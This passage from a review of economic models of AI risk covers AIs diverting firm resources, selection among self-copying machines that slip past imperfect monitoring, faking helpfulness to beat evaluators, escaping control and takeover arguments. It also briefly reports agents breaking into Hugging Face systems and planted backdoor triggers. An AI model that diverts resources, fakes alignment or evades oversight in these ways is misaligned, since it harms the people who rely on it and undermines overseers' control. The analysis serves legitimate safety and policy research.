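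When firms share a risk, verification also makes a loss less likely, and its total effect on welfare can be positive or negative. In the numerical example for this part of the model, the benefit from lower risk is about four times as large as the wage effect, so more verification by every firm would raise welfare. A more dependable result is that firms would do better to move a little money from capacity to verification. Diversion would then fall and useful output would stay the same or rise, with total spending unchanged.

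The analysis so far assumes that each AI is too small to affect wages or the chance of a loss. That assumption fits badly if many firms rent their AI from one company, or if copies of one system cooperate. Pinter therefore considers a controller that directs the AIs of many firms and adds up their profits and scores. This controller takes into account that diversion lowers the wages its firms pay, which makes diversion cheaper, but also endangers the profits of all its firms, which makes diversion more expensive.

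If diversion carries no common risk, then with Pinter's values for this extension, independent AIs divert 33% of capacity and a single controller of all firms diverts 49%. If ξ is 1 and a common loss destroys half of output, independent AIs divert 38% and a single controller diverts 24%. The chance of a loss is then 32% with independent AIs and 21% with a single controller. In the illustration with two outcomes, where a loss destroys 99% of output, a single controller would divert nothing.

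In most takeover arguments, coordination among AIs increases the danger, but here it can make people safer. It does so only because the controller wants the firms it serves to make money, and a disaster would reduce their profits.

### What the model leaves out

An AI in Pinter's model can misuse a firm's computers, but it can't seize the firm. It can't divert all of the computing capacity either, because production requires useful AI, which makes the last useful unit immensely profitable. In the loyalty inequality, the model determines what an AI gains from staying in its job but omits the prize and the odds of a revolt. Prices affect how the AI divides its effort between useful work and the side task. A takeover would decide who controls the capacity and the profit and whether the owners can object, and changing wages wouldn't necessarily make that unattractive.

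The AI's objective is also fixed and always includes the firm's profit, unlike in models where the AIs' goals evolve. Pinter suggests an AI might care about profit because revenue pays for its computing power. An AI that could get computing power elsewhere would lose that reason. Without some stake in the profit, it would divert everything it could, however cheap labor became.

Pinter also assumes the disaster, choosing how likely diversion makes a common loss and how much the loss destroys, so the model can't support step 6 of the takeover argument, that the outcome is very bad for humans. People can also recover in the model. In a version that runs over many years, people who lose 20% of their income install 20% less AI capacity for the next year. Useful AI becomes scarcer, the AIs divert 7.5% of capacity instead of 10%, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. Diversion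 and risk climb back as people rebuild the capacity. This self-correction requires that people still own what is left after the disaster.

In Pinter's model, automating more human work reduces diversion, even though it weakens the part of the discipline that works through wages. When the share of tasks that need people falls from 65% to 55%, with capacity held fixed, useful AI work becomes more rewarding because it can replace people in more tasks. Diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity, output rises by about 5%, and wages fall by 11%. Some of the reduction in diversion would be lost if firms responded by installing more AI.

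To guide AIs towards useful work, prices must also reflect what people want. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that they may stop doing so once AIs shop for people. In a large market, prices stay roughly right if the AIs' mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction. But many shoppers using the same AI system could easily end up with the same mistake, and a high price would then reward work that appeals mainly to the shopping AIs.

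### A leak that no price slows down

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe misaligned AI as a steady drain on the economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, the scarce resource is people's capacity to check it. Unchecked work can pass its tests and meet its targets while failing to do what people intended, and it uses up resources all the same. They call the waste a leak and set it equal to

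(1 − τ)(1 − *v*)L,

where L is the amount of AI labor in use, *v* is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ is how well aligned the AIs are, from 0 to 1. The stock of capital grows each year by output minus consumption, wear and the leak.

Suppose firms use 100 units of AI labor, people check 40 of them, and τ is 0.9. The leak is 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 6. If output is 100, consumption 80 and wear 10, capital grows by 4 a year. If firms double their AI labor while people still check only 40 units, the checked share falls to 20% and the leak rises to 0.1 × 0.8 × 200 = 16. Only checked work adds to useful output, so output stays at 100 and capital shrinks by 6 a year, even though measured activity would look strong.

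The example holds τ constant, but Catalini and colleagues expect alignment to decline unless people maintain it. Alignment settles at T/(T + D), where T is the time people spend on oversight and D is the pressure to drift, which grows as AI takes on more work that is impractical for people to check. If D is 0.4, alignment settles at 0.2 when T is 0.1 and at about 0.56 when T is 0.5. People may also get worse at checking as AI takes over the junior work that used to give them experience. Similar AI systems tend to miss the same errors, so having them check one another may not solve the problem.

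The AIs in this model make no choices. The leak is assumed to be the product of three quantities, so the model can't be used to test whether an AI gains by misbehaving. It also takes the wage and the amount firms will spend on checking as given, so it lacks the restraint in Pinter's economy, where useful AI work becomes more rewarding as it becomes scarcer. Leaving out that restraint probably makes the leak look harder to stop than it would be. Pinter, however, lets firms buy as much verification as they are willing to pay for and ignores the possibility that too few people can do it.

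The two models also disagree about how much checking firms will do on their own. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will check too little, because each bears only part of the damage its AI causes and its checking produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use. They would make firms liable for the damage or require them to insure against it. In Pinter's model, the wage effect works in the opposite direction, and firms may check too much if there is no common risk. But people worried about takeover think there is a common risk, and in that case Pinter's result also favors spending more on verification, provided the money would otherwise have gone to new capacity.

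Catalini and colleagues also state a value judgement that other models leave implicit. Their welfare measure counts the resources that AIs consume with a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the AIs are treated as parasites and the leak is pure waste, while at λ = 1 they are treated as humanity's successors, whose consumption can make up for the loss of ours. At λ = 1, a leak that ended human consumption could still count as a good outcome, so whether step 6 holds depends on the modeller's choice of λ.

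## Selection among AI systems that make more AI

The AIs in Pinter's economy keep the same goals, and prices change only how they pursue those goals. But the goals of AI systems could shift from one generation to the next, because people copy some systems more than others and AIs increasingly help build their successors. If systems that favor their own spread multiply faster than the rest, they will eventually crowd the rest out, even if no AI plans a takeover.

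### Hendrycks's argument and Cowen's request

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection among AI systems is likely. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. As *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates them, individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't mention genes, so they can hold for AI systems too.

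In nature, selection often favors selfish behavior, by which Hendrycks means behavior that spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, whatever the individual intends. Lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers are then more ready to mate, so a lion that cared for all cubs equally would leave fewer of its own. Similarly, if some companies tell their AIs never to break the law and others tell theirs not to get caught, the AIs with the looser rule have more options, so they tend to perform better and other companies copy them. Hendrycks adds that millions of AI generations might fit into a human lifetime.

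Cowen asked for a model here too. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, he wrote that he didn't understand why Hendrycks, who put the chance of doom above 80%, found the argument so strong. He wanted the model to include two features. First, people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least early on, so AIs will evolve to please people for a while. Second, people can offer AIs contracts, which may produce the best possible result if the AIs don't mind risk.

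Contracts would do little against selection, because they change what an agent chooses, and Hendrycks is worried about which agents multiply. Cowen's point about pleasing people is a more serious objection, because if people decide which AIs to copy, it isn't obvious why selfish ones would multiply most.

### Domesticated AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their whole objection on who does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions hold for dogs as well as wolves, but breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have bred many to be meek and obedient. People likewise decide which AI systems to build, release and copy. Selection by people can still produce something dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI, but it gives no general reason to expect AIs with a drive to survive and dominate.

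Hendrycks anticipated the objection in an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argued that competition limits developers' choices by pushing them towards whatever keeps them in business. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its AIs, others can still build selfish ones that do better. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition hasn't made aircraft or nuclear power more dangerous, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, the cost of legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

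They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", meaning that they copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power. Boudry repeats this warning in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), though, as the title indicates, he does not think it is imminent.

Aircraft are a favorable comparison because everyone can see a crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that engineers understand neural networks much less well than aircraft, but they point out that breeders long managed without knowing how inheritance works. That is true, but breeders still had to notice a trait, such as biting in dogs, to select against it. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", so their objection covers only the traits that people can see. They also write that nobody has given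 a compelling reason to expect AIs to become slightly more selfish in each generation without the designers responding, but two economists have built a model in which this happens.

### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which machines make both goods for people and more machines. When an earlier draft appeared in 2023, Cowen wrote in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title that "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

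Each firm runs one machine, which wears out after one period. The firm decides how much electricity to give the machine, but the software controls how the machine uses it. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, software included, and then uses the remaining electricity to make goods. An efficient machine has an *h* of 1, just enough to replace itself.

Suppose people have a fixed supply of electricity, and 100 machines turn it into 200 units of output. Replacing the machines uses 100 of those units, and people consume the other 100. If 200 machines share the electricity, they produce 267 units, and people consume the 67 left after replacement. If 300 machines share it, they produce 300 units, all of which go to replacing them, and people get nothing.

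Now suppose an error raises *h* to 1.01 in a few machines. Whether this variant spreads depends on what buyers can see.

If firms can read the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay anything for the variant. In the example, the electricity for one machine costs as much as one unit of goods. An efficient machine makes one unit, which covers the cost. The variant makes 0.99 units and 1.01 worthless copies, so a firm would lose money by running it and leaves it switched off. This protection depends on prices. If every machine sold for the same price as a unit of goods, firms would earn as much from making machines as from making goods, and the variant would spread even though firms could identify it. Ely and Szentes prove that some prices stop the variant, but not that a market will reach them.

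If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant sells for the same price and gets as much electricity as the others. Its numbers grow by 1% per generation while the others only replace themselves. Once it has displaced them, the number of machines rises from 100 to almost 300 in about 110 generations, if people keep them all running. Growth stops when each machine gets just enough electricity to replace itself, since no variant can then make more copies than the rest. People still own the electricity and could unplug any machine, but electricity is by then worth nothing, so no firm saves money by unplugging one.

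This model bears on step 2 of the takeover argument, because it shows how AIs with harmful goals could become common without anyone designing them, and on step 6, because people end up with nothing. Steps 3 to 5 don't arise, because no machine in the model wants anything or resists anyone.

### Almost perfect monitoring

Ely and Szentes focus mainly on the case where buyers have partial information. Each new machine comes with a measurement of how many copies its parent made, equal to the true number plus an error between −*a* and *a*.

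An efficient machine makes one copy, so its measurement never exceeds 1 + *a*. The harshest thing buyers can do without punishing efficient machines is to destroy every machine whose parent measured more than that. A variant that makes *h* copies escapes if the error is no more than 1 + *a* − *h*. If G(*x*) is the chance that the error is at most *x*, the variant leaves on average at least

*h* × G(1 + *a* − *h*)

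copies that buyers treat as normal. The variant spreads if this is more than 1.

At *h* = 1 the expression equals G(*a*), which is 1, because the error never exceeds *a*. As *h* rises, the expression changes at the rate

G(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *g* is the density of the error, a measure of how common errors of about a given size are. At *h* = 1 the rate is 1 − *g*(*a*). Ely and Szentes assume that the density has no jumps, so it must fall to zero at the largest possible error, and the rate is 1. A variant that makes slightly more than one copy therefore always spreads.

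Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the error has a triangular distribution, with a density that peaks at 0 and falls linearly to zero at −0.1 and 0.1. Buyers then catch a variant that makes *d* extra copies with probability 50*d*².

| Copies per machine | Chance that buyers catch it | Growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.125% | 1.0037 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.0050 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.919 |

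Variants that make too many extra copies die out, while those that make few enough spread. Halving the number of extra copies halves the advantage but cuts the risk to a quarter, so the advantage always outweighs the risk when the number is small enough. Ely and Szentes conclude from this that unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable economy is the one in which people consume nothing.

The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. In the table, the best variant gains about 0.5% per generation. If one machine in a million carries it, it needs about 2,800 generations to become as common as the efficient machines. That would take 700 years at one generation every three months, though Hendrycks expects AI generations to become much shorter. If monitoring is ten times as precise, the best variant gains only about 0.005% per generation and needs about 280,000 generations. More precise monitoring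 doesn't make the efficient economy stable, but it may give people enough time to notice that their consumption is falling.

### What the result depends on

The following checks are not from Ely and Szentes. The simplest changes the shape of the measurement error. Suppose every error between −0.1 and 0.1 is equally likely, so the density doesn't fall to zero at the edge. If buyers destroy every machine with an impossible measurement, they catch a variant with 1.01 copies 5% of the time, and its growth factor is 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96. Every other variant shrinks too, because each extra hundredth of a copy adds 1% to its growth and 5 percentage points to its risk of being caught. The efficient economy is therefore stable, even though monitoring is far from perfect. With errors of this shape, variants could invade only if the largest possible error, *a*, were above 0.5.

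This shows that the result comes from how rare the largest errors are, not from imperfect monitoring in general. It doesn't refute the theorem, whose assumption of a density without jumps is more realistic because large errors are usually rarer than small ones.

The model also suggests a remedy. Its buyers accept any measurement that an efficient machine could have produced, however unlikely, so they destroy a machine only if its parent measured more than 1.1. If a rule lowered that threshold to 1.09, and measurement errors followed a triangular distribution, efficient machines would lose 0.5% of their copies, for a growth factor of 0.995. The variant with 1.01 copies would lose 2%, for a factor of 0.990, and every other variant would also fall behind the efficient machines. People would give up about half a percent of their consumption to replace the destroyed machines. The rule would have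 to bind everyone, because nearly all the destroyed machines would be efficient and no single buyer would gain by destroying them.

The model also assumes that every machine passes on an exact copy of its software. If firms reinstalled the original software on just 1% of new machines, the variant with 1.01 copies would have a growth factor of about 0.995 and die out. Developers usually copy a model from a stored file, so a fault that appears in one running copy doesn't pass to the others. The assumption fits better where AI systems write the code or training data for their successors, because a fault could then get into the stored file.

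The model also doesn't let anyone pay for closer inspection. Thoroughly examining 1% of machines and destroying the offspring of any variant found would have the same effect as the reinstallation. Inspectors would have to recognize a variant that differs by a hundredth of a copy, which is hard, but they would need to do so in only one case in a hundred.

In Marginal Revolution, Cowen proposed adding rising costs, which he thought would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and a wider range of contracts, which he thought might help. Rising costs would probably change little, because the fixed supply of electricity already makes each further machine less productive. That limits how many machines there are but doesn't determine which kind. Contracts would help only if the software responded to payment, and in this model it doesn't.

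### Agents that refuse to trade with selfish ones

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) assumes humans have no control over AIs and asks whether AIs could keep one another aligned. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they have to trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. In every round some farms close, and new farms go to existing owners in proportion to their investment. An agent that gives away half its beer therefore expands half as fast as one that gives nothing, and generosity dies out unless it brings some other advantage.

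That advantage could come from trade. If generous agents refuse to trade with selfish ones, a lone selfish agent can't make any beer. But generous agents that trade with everybody do as well as the strict ones, so they can replace them, and selfish agents can then find partners. Adding a rule against trading with these lenient agents creates the same problem again, because nobody enforces the last rule in the chain. Chassang proves that any finite chain of rules fails in this way. Agents can withstand rare invaders if they refuse to trade with anyone less strict than themselves, including anyone less strict about this rule.

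Strict agents can't withstand many selfish invaders at once. Suppose strict agents give away half their beer, and both kinds trade only with their own kind. If a fraction *u* of agents is selfish, a selfish agent finds a partner with probability *u*, while a strict agent finds one with probability 1 − *u* but invests only half its beer. The selfish agents therefore grow faster once *u* exceeds (1 − *u*)/2, or one-third of the population. After that, strict agents could return only if they grew to more than two-thirds of the population. If rare random changes turn each kind into the other equally often, the strict agents' long-run share is about 0.2% with ten farms and shrinks towards zero as farms are added.

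Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" agents, which give beer away and refuse trades when they are a large enough majority and otherwise behave like selfish agents. While pragmatic agents are a minority, selfish agents have no advantage over them. In a version of the model with only pragmatic and selfish agents, and with suitable thresholds, the whole population is pragmatic at least half the time in the long run.

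The theory guided a simulation of 100 farms, each run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna model. Every agent followed a written constitution of at most ten short principles and could read its partner's constitution before trading. In each round 40 farms closed, and each new farm inherited the constitution of the farm that won it. The agents revised their constitutions after every round, and each farm had a 25% chance of the model rewriting one principle from scratch. Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each starting constitution, with 100 rounds per run.

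| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Total beer made | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give away half the beer | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who don't share | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who aren't selective | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic version | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

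The strictest agents gave people a larger share of the beer than those with the simpler rule, but hardly any more beer, because they refused so many useful trades. The pragmatic agents gave people about 25% more than the strictest ones did. But the share they gave people declined in every case, and with the first three constitutions it had fallen to about 6% in the last twenty rounds.

Selection was only one cause of that decline. The agents had little space for their principles, and notes about which seeds grew best pushed out the promises to people. Chassang also chose unusually high rates of replacement and rewriting to keep the simulation cheap. If new farms went to owners at random, any remaining decline would come from the rewriting alone, and the difference between the two declines would measure the effect of selection.

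The remedy also requires agents that can verify one another's principles and can't produce much alone. Chassang acknowledges that both are strong assumptions. The second would fail for an AI company that did everything itself, since it would have no trading partners to lose.

Chassang finds a partial parallel in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that the agents copied themselves, but they shared a message board. Through it, later agents adopted the methods of earlier ones, along with a mistaken belief about how the evaluators scored their task. So pieces of text may spread among AIs instead of whole systems. But one agent read on the board that others had broken into Hugging Face's machines, judged this unethical and declined to join in.

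### When AIs need people to recover

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would lead machines to do so. They consider a lineage, meaning all copies of an AI that share parameters and infrastructure. Each copy either helps people, which reduces its growth by a fraction *c*, or uses all its resources to multiply. In each training cycle, a failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*. People then restore some of the copies.

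Suppose *p* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1, and people restore only the copies that helped them. If a fraction *f* of copies helps, the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − 0.1*f* in a normal cycle and to *f* after a failure. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth,

0.05 log *f* + 0.95 log(1 − 0.1*f*).

This is highest at *f* = 0.5. A lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. Helping people therefore protects a lineage from being wiped out, even if no copy understands this or cares about people.

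The insurance loses value if people restore the wrong copies or if the AI can restore itself. Let *q* be the chance that people restore a copy that helped, and 1 − *q* the chance that they restore one that didn't. Let *k* be the AI's own capacity to restore copies, as a fraction of people's capacity. Lo and Zhao show that the fraction of helpful copies settles at

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q* + *k*)/(2*q* − 1),

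or at zero if this is negative.

| AI's own capacity to restore (*k*) | Helpful copies if *q* = 1 | Helpful copies if *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 34.2% |
| 0.2 | 31.0% | 23.6% |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 2.5% |

With these values of *p* and *c*, no copies help once the AI can do about 53% as much as people, however carefully people choose. If the AI can't restore itself at all, *q* still has to be above 0.74.

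People may die out even if some AI copies help them. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If a helpful copy does twice as much good as a selfish one does harm, and the influence of AI has no upper limit, at least a third of the copies must help for people to survive. If the AIs can also outgrow people without human support, both populations grow when *k* is 0.1, but people die out when *k* is 0.2, even though a quarter or more of the copies may still be helping them.

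If the AI can't restore itself at all, it can't drive people to extinction. As the human population shrinks, the AIs recover less well from each failure, and they do less harm as their own numbers fall. If the AI can restore itself and people's capacity to help grows with their numbers, chance may determine the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different random failures, and people secured lasting growth within ten human generations in 52% of them.

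The AI's dependence on people can weaken in several ways. A lineage may do better by investing in its own recovery than by helping people. Even if it doesn't, a growing number of AIs may have to share the same human capacity, which has the same effect as raising *k*. People may also stop choosing carefully which AIs to help, because checking takes effort and, if everyone benefits equally from helpful AIs, those who check do worse than those who leave it to others.

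The extinction result depends on the assumption that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth, which Lo and Zhao don't derive from anything more basic. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the inputs. Mixing helpful and selfish behavior also provides insurance only if copies in one lineage act independently. If they all acted alike, mixing would bring no benefit, and the best lineage would normally be entirely helpful or entirely selfish.

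Lo and Zhao also examine direct control, the case Boudry and Friederich rely on. Suppose helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, escaping control reduces it by 20%, and evaluators misjudge 10% of AIs. If AIs judged selfish lose 10% of their growth as a penalty, selfish AIs still grow faster than helpful ones. If the penalty is 90%, fakers grow fastest, because evaluators sometimes penalize helpful AIs by mistake but never penalize fakers. Helpful AIs grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

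Even then, the gains may not last after control ends. If helping reduces growth by 5% per cycle, failures are rare and people don't favor helpful AIs, the size of a helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles. That is about one human generation if each cycle takes six months.

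## Models that start from a probability of catastrophe

Lo and Zhao ask whether people would survive alongside AI systems that multiply. Many economists instead take the probability of catastrophe as given and work out how people should respond, for example how much growth to give up or how much to spend on safety. Other writers try to calculate that probability, either by multiplying estimates for each step of the takeover argument or by simulating how people might lose control.

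### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

In a 2024 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk people should accept. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) summarizes the surprising result that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. For example, if AI would extend someone's remaining life from 40 years to 80, and every year is worth the same, that person should accept up to a 50% chance of dying now, even with no extra income.

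Extra income alone is a weaker reason to take the risk, because it matters less to people who are already rich. The results of *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) depend heavily on how much less. P(doom) is common shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The paper compares a world whose economy grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over all important decisions. People might hand these over voluntarily, since slow human decisions hold back everything else. If the AI's goals fit human welfare and stay that way, the economy grows by 30% a year in the main case. If the goals don't fit, people die out.

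Let W₀ be total welfare without a takeover, with later years discounted, and Wₐ total welfare after a good takeover. Extinction counts as zero. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*)Wₐ ≥ W₀, so the highest acceptable chance of extinction is

*p* = 1 − W₀/Wₐ.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, *p* can be as high as 45%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, *p* can't exceed about 0.001%. A planner acting for a representative person would then reject the technology unless it was almost perfectly safe. Growiec (2026) gave the same figures in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, at a seminar in February.

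The 0.001% figure also depends on how high consumption is at the start. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive, and their tables fit a starting level of about 47,000. At that level, under the more realistic assumption, people already have 99.998% of the welfare that any amount of consumption could give them, so growth can add almost nothing, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption. The value of life that US agencies use implies that a year of life is worth only about 4.5 years of consumption. A starting level of 5.5 would match that value, and the acceptable risk would then be about 10%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so the decision would again depend on whose estimate is right.

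### How much to spend on safety

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. At the best level of spending,

*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × V.

Here *s* is the share of GDP that goes to reducing the risk, δ is the chance of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, and V at 180, the right side is 0.018, so spending should be about 1.8% of GDP.

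The full model lets η and δ change with spending. In Jones's main case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. The best plan is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This amount depends heavily on the initial risk.

| Chance of extinction without spending | Best spending per year, share of GDP | Chance that remains |
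|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |

These amounts are large because US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. With Jones's other values, spending is worthwhile once the risk exceeds roughly 0.24%, so anyone who accepts those values but wants to spend nothing has to believe the risk is lower.

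The least certain input is how well the spending works. If a full year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, the best level of spending would be zero. Jones drew ten million random combinations of inputs, and the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the draws. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. The risk in Jones's model also includes people using AI to make a deadly virus, so the result would hold even if no AI ever tried to take control.

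Growiec and Prettner get much higher figures. Even when each doubling of consumption adds the same welfare, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is high partly because the payment removes the whole risk for certain, while in Jones's model each further dollar reduces the risk by less. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), however, argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it.

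Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the main unknown. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance that people lose control during 18 months of full-speed development. A regulator promises to keep the risk below about 1% a month and to delay AI by at most a year. Without protection, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the permitted monthly risk. If a lab puts all its computing power into safety research, the risk halves every 2.9 months, so the lab needs about 17 months to reach the limit and has 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

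Gan's main policy is to do only safety research at first and develop more capable models afterwards. Because computing power quadruples each year, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity at which both promises hold, the policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. It also reduces the value customers get from AI services over five years by 13%.

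The same equations would give a different policy if the starting risk were much lower. If every month's risk were scaled down so that the total at full speed was about 2.4%, even the most capable model would stay under the ceiling without any safety research.

### Multiplying the steps

All these results need a starting estimate of the risk, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for making one. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's 2022 report, which gives six premises about the period up to 2070 and a probability for each, given that the earlier ones are true.

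| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation well enough to seek power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until people lose power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
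| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The chain shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can change 40% to 5%, which lowers the total to about 0.6%. But Carlsmith estimates the fourth premise by judgement, and it covers most of what the earlier sections were meant to derive, including what the AI would gain by seizing power and lose if it failed.

The interactive software built on Carlsmith's chain lets users enter their own estimates or those of the experts who reviewed the report. The reviewers' estimates varied widely, with a median of about 9%, and a few reviewers were reluctant to accept the breakdown at all.

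In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive. Scientists could fail to produce very powerful AI, people could ban it, its goals could make it harmless, or people could detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. With a 10% chance of success for each, it is 66%, and with a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

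They argue that this makes optimism harder to defend. Suppose there is a 20% chance that very powerful AI will ever exist. To keep the total risk below 5%, an optimist must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. The arithmetic is right, but the starting point favors pessimists because it counts powerful AI as fatal unless something on the list prevents it. In Carlsmith's chain, by contrast, people survive unless six things all go wrong.

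### Steps that fail together, and missing paths

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if people estimate each step separately and forget that the steps have common causes. Suppose someone thinks the pessimist, who gives each of the four survival stories a 10% chance, and the strong optimist, who gives each 90%, are equally likely to be right. Averaging story by story gives each a 50% chance, which implies a 6.25% risk of catastrophe. The correct risk is about 33%, the average of 66% if the pessimist is right and 0.01% if the optimist is.

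The method still works if the later estimates are adjusted for earlier failures. If science doesn't prevent powerful AI, that is evidence that the pessimist is right, so the chance that a ban also fails is 82% instead of 50%. The next two chances of failure are 89% and 90%, and multiplying all four gives 33%. Few people adjust their estimates this carefully, so a product of separate guesses is likely to be too low if the guesses depend on the same facts, such as how hard alignment is.

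Making one story more likely can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI that could destroy a small city, and a safety system that stops it. Since there is no disaster, nobody bans more powerful AI. Suppose better oversight raises its chance of success from 50% to 60% but lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe then rises from 6.25% to 6.5%.

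A chain can also leave out whole paths. Growiec and Prettner include two paths to catastrophe. Let *p*₁ be the chance that AI able to replace all human work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that initially good goals later go wrong and the AI resists correction. Then

*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

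With *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₂ = 0.5 and both other chances at 0.3, the first path gives 12% and the second adds 8.4%, for a total of 20.4%. A chain that stopped at initial misalignment would miss about two-fifths of that total. Leaving out a survival story instead makes the estimate too high. If a fifth story, such as rival AIs holding one another in check, had a 20% chance after the other four failed, the estimated probability of catastrophe would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

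As users of the software allowed for more uncertainty about the premises, the median risk estimate from Carlsmith's chain fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The average, which is what matters for a decision, barely changed. For example, suppose there are two premises, and each has a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal odds. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their average is 25%, the same as if each premise had a probability of 50%.

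### Simulating a loss of control

Other writers calculate the risk from things that people might measure. One LessWrong user who heard Cowen's complaint proposed a model with two variables. One is *r*, the share of deliberately planted triggers that testers can find in a model. A planted trigger is a phrase, such as "gingerbread", that makes the model produce a particular harmful output. The other is *g*, the share of GDP that AI produces. The risk is the share of triggers that testers miss multiplied by a factor that rises with *g*:

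(1 − *r*)/(1 + e^(3 − 6*g*)).

If testers find 80% of the triggers, the risk is 1.7% when AI produces a tenth of GDP, 10% when it produces half and 18% when it produces nine-tenths. The 3 and the 6 come from a small set of historical slave revolts, with the enslaved share of the population in place of AI's share of GDP. The modeller had little confidence in these two numbers. If the 3 were a 5, the risk at half of GDP would be 2.4% instead of 10%. The formula also gives a risk of almost 1% when AI produces nothing, which can't be right for a danger that comes from depending on AI.

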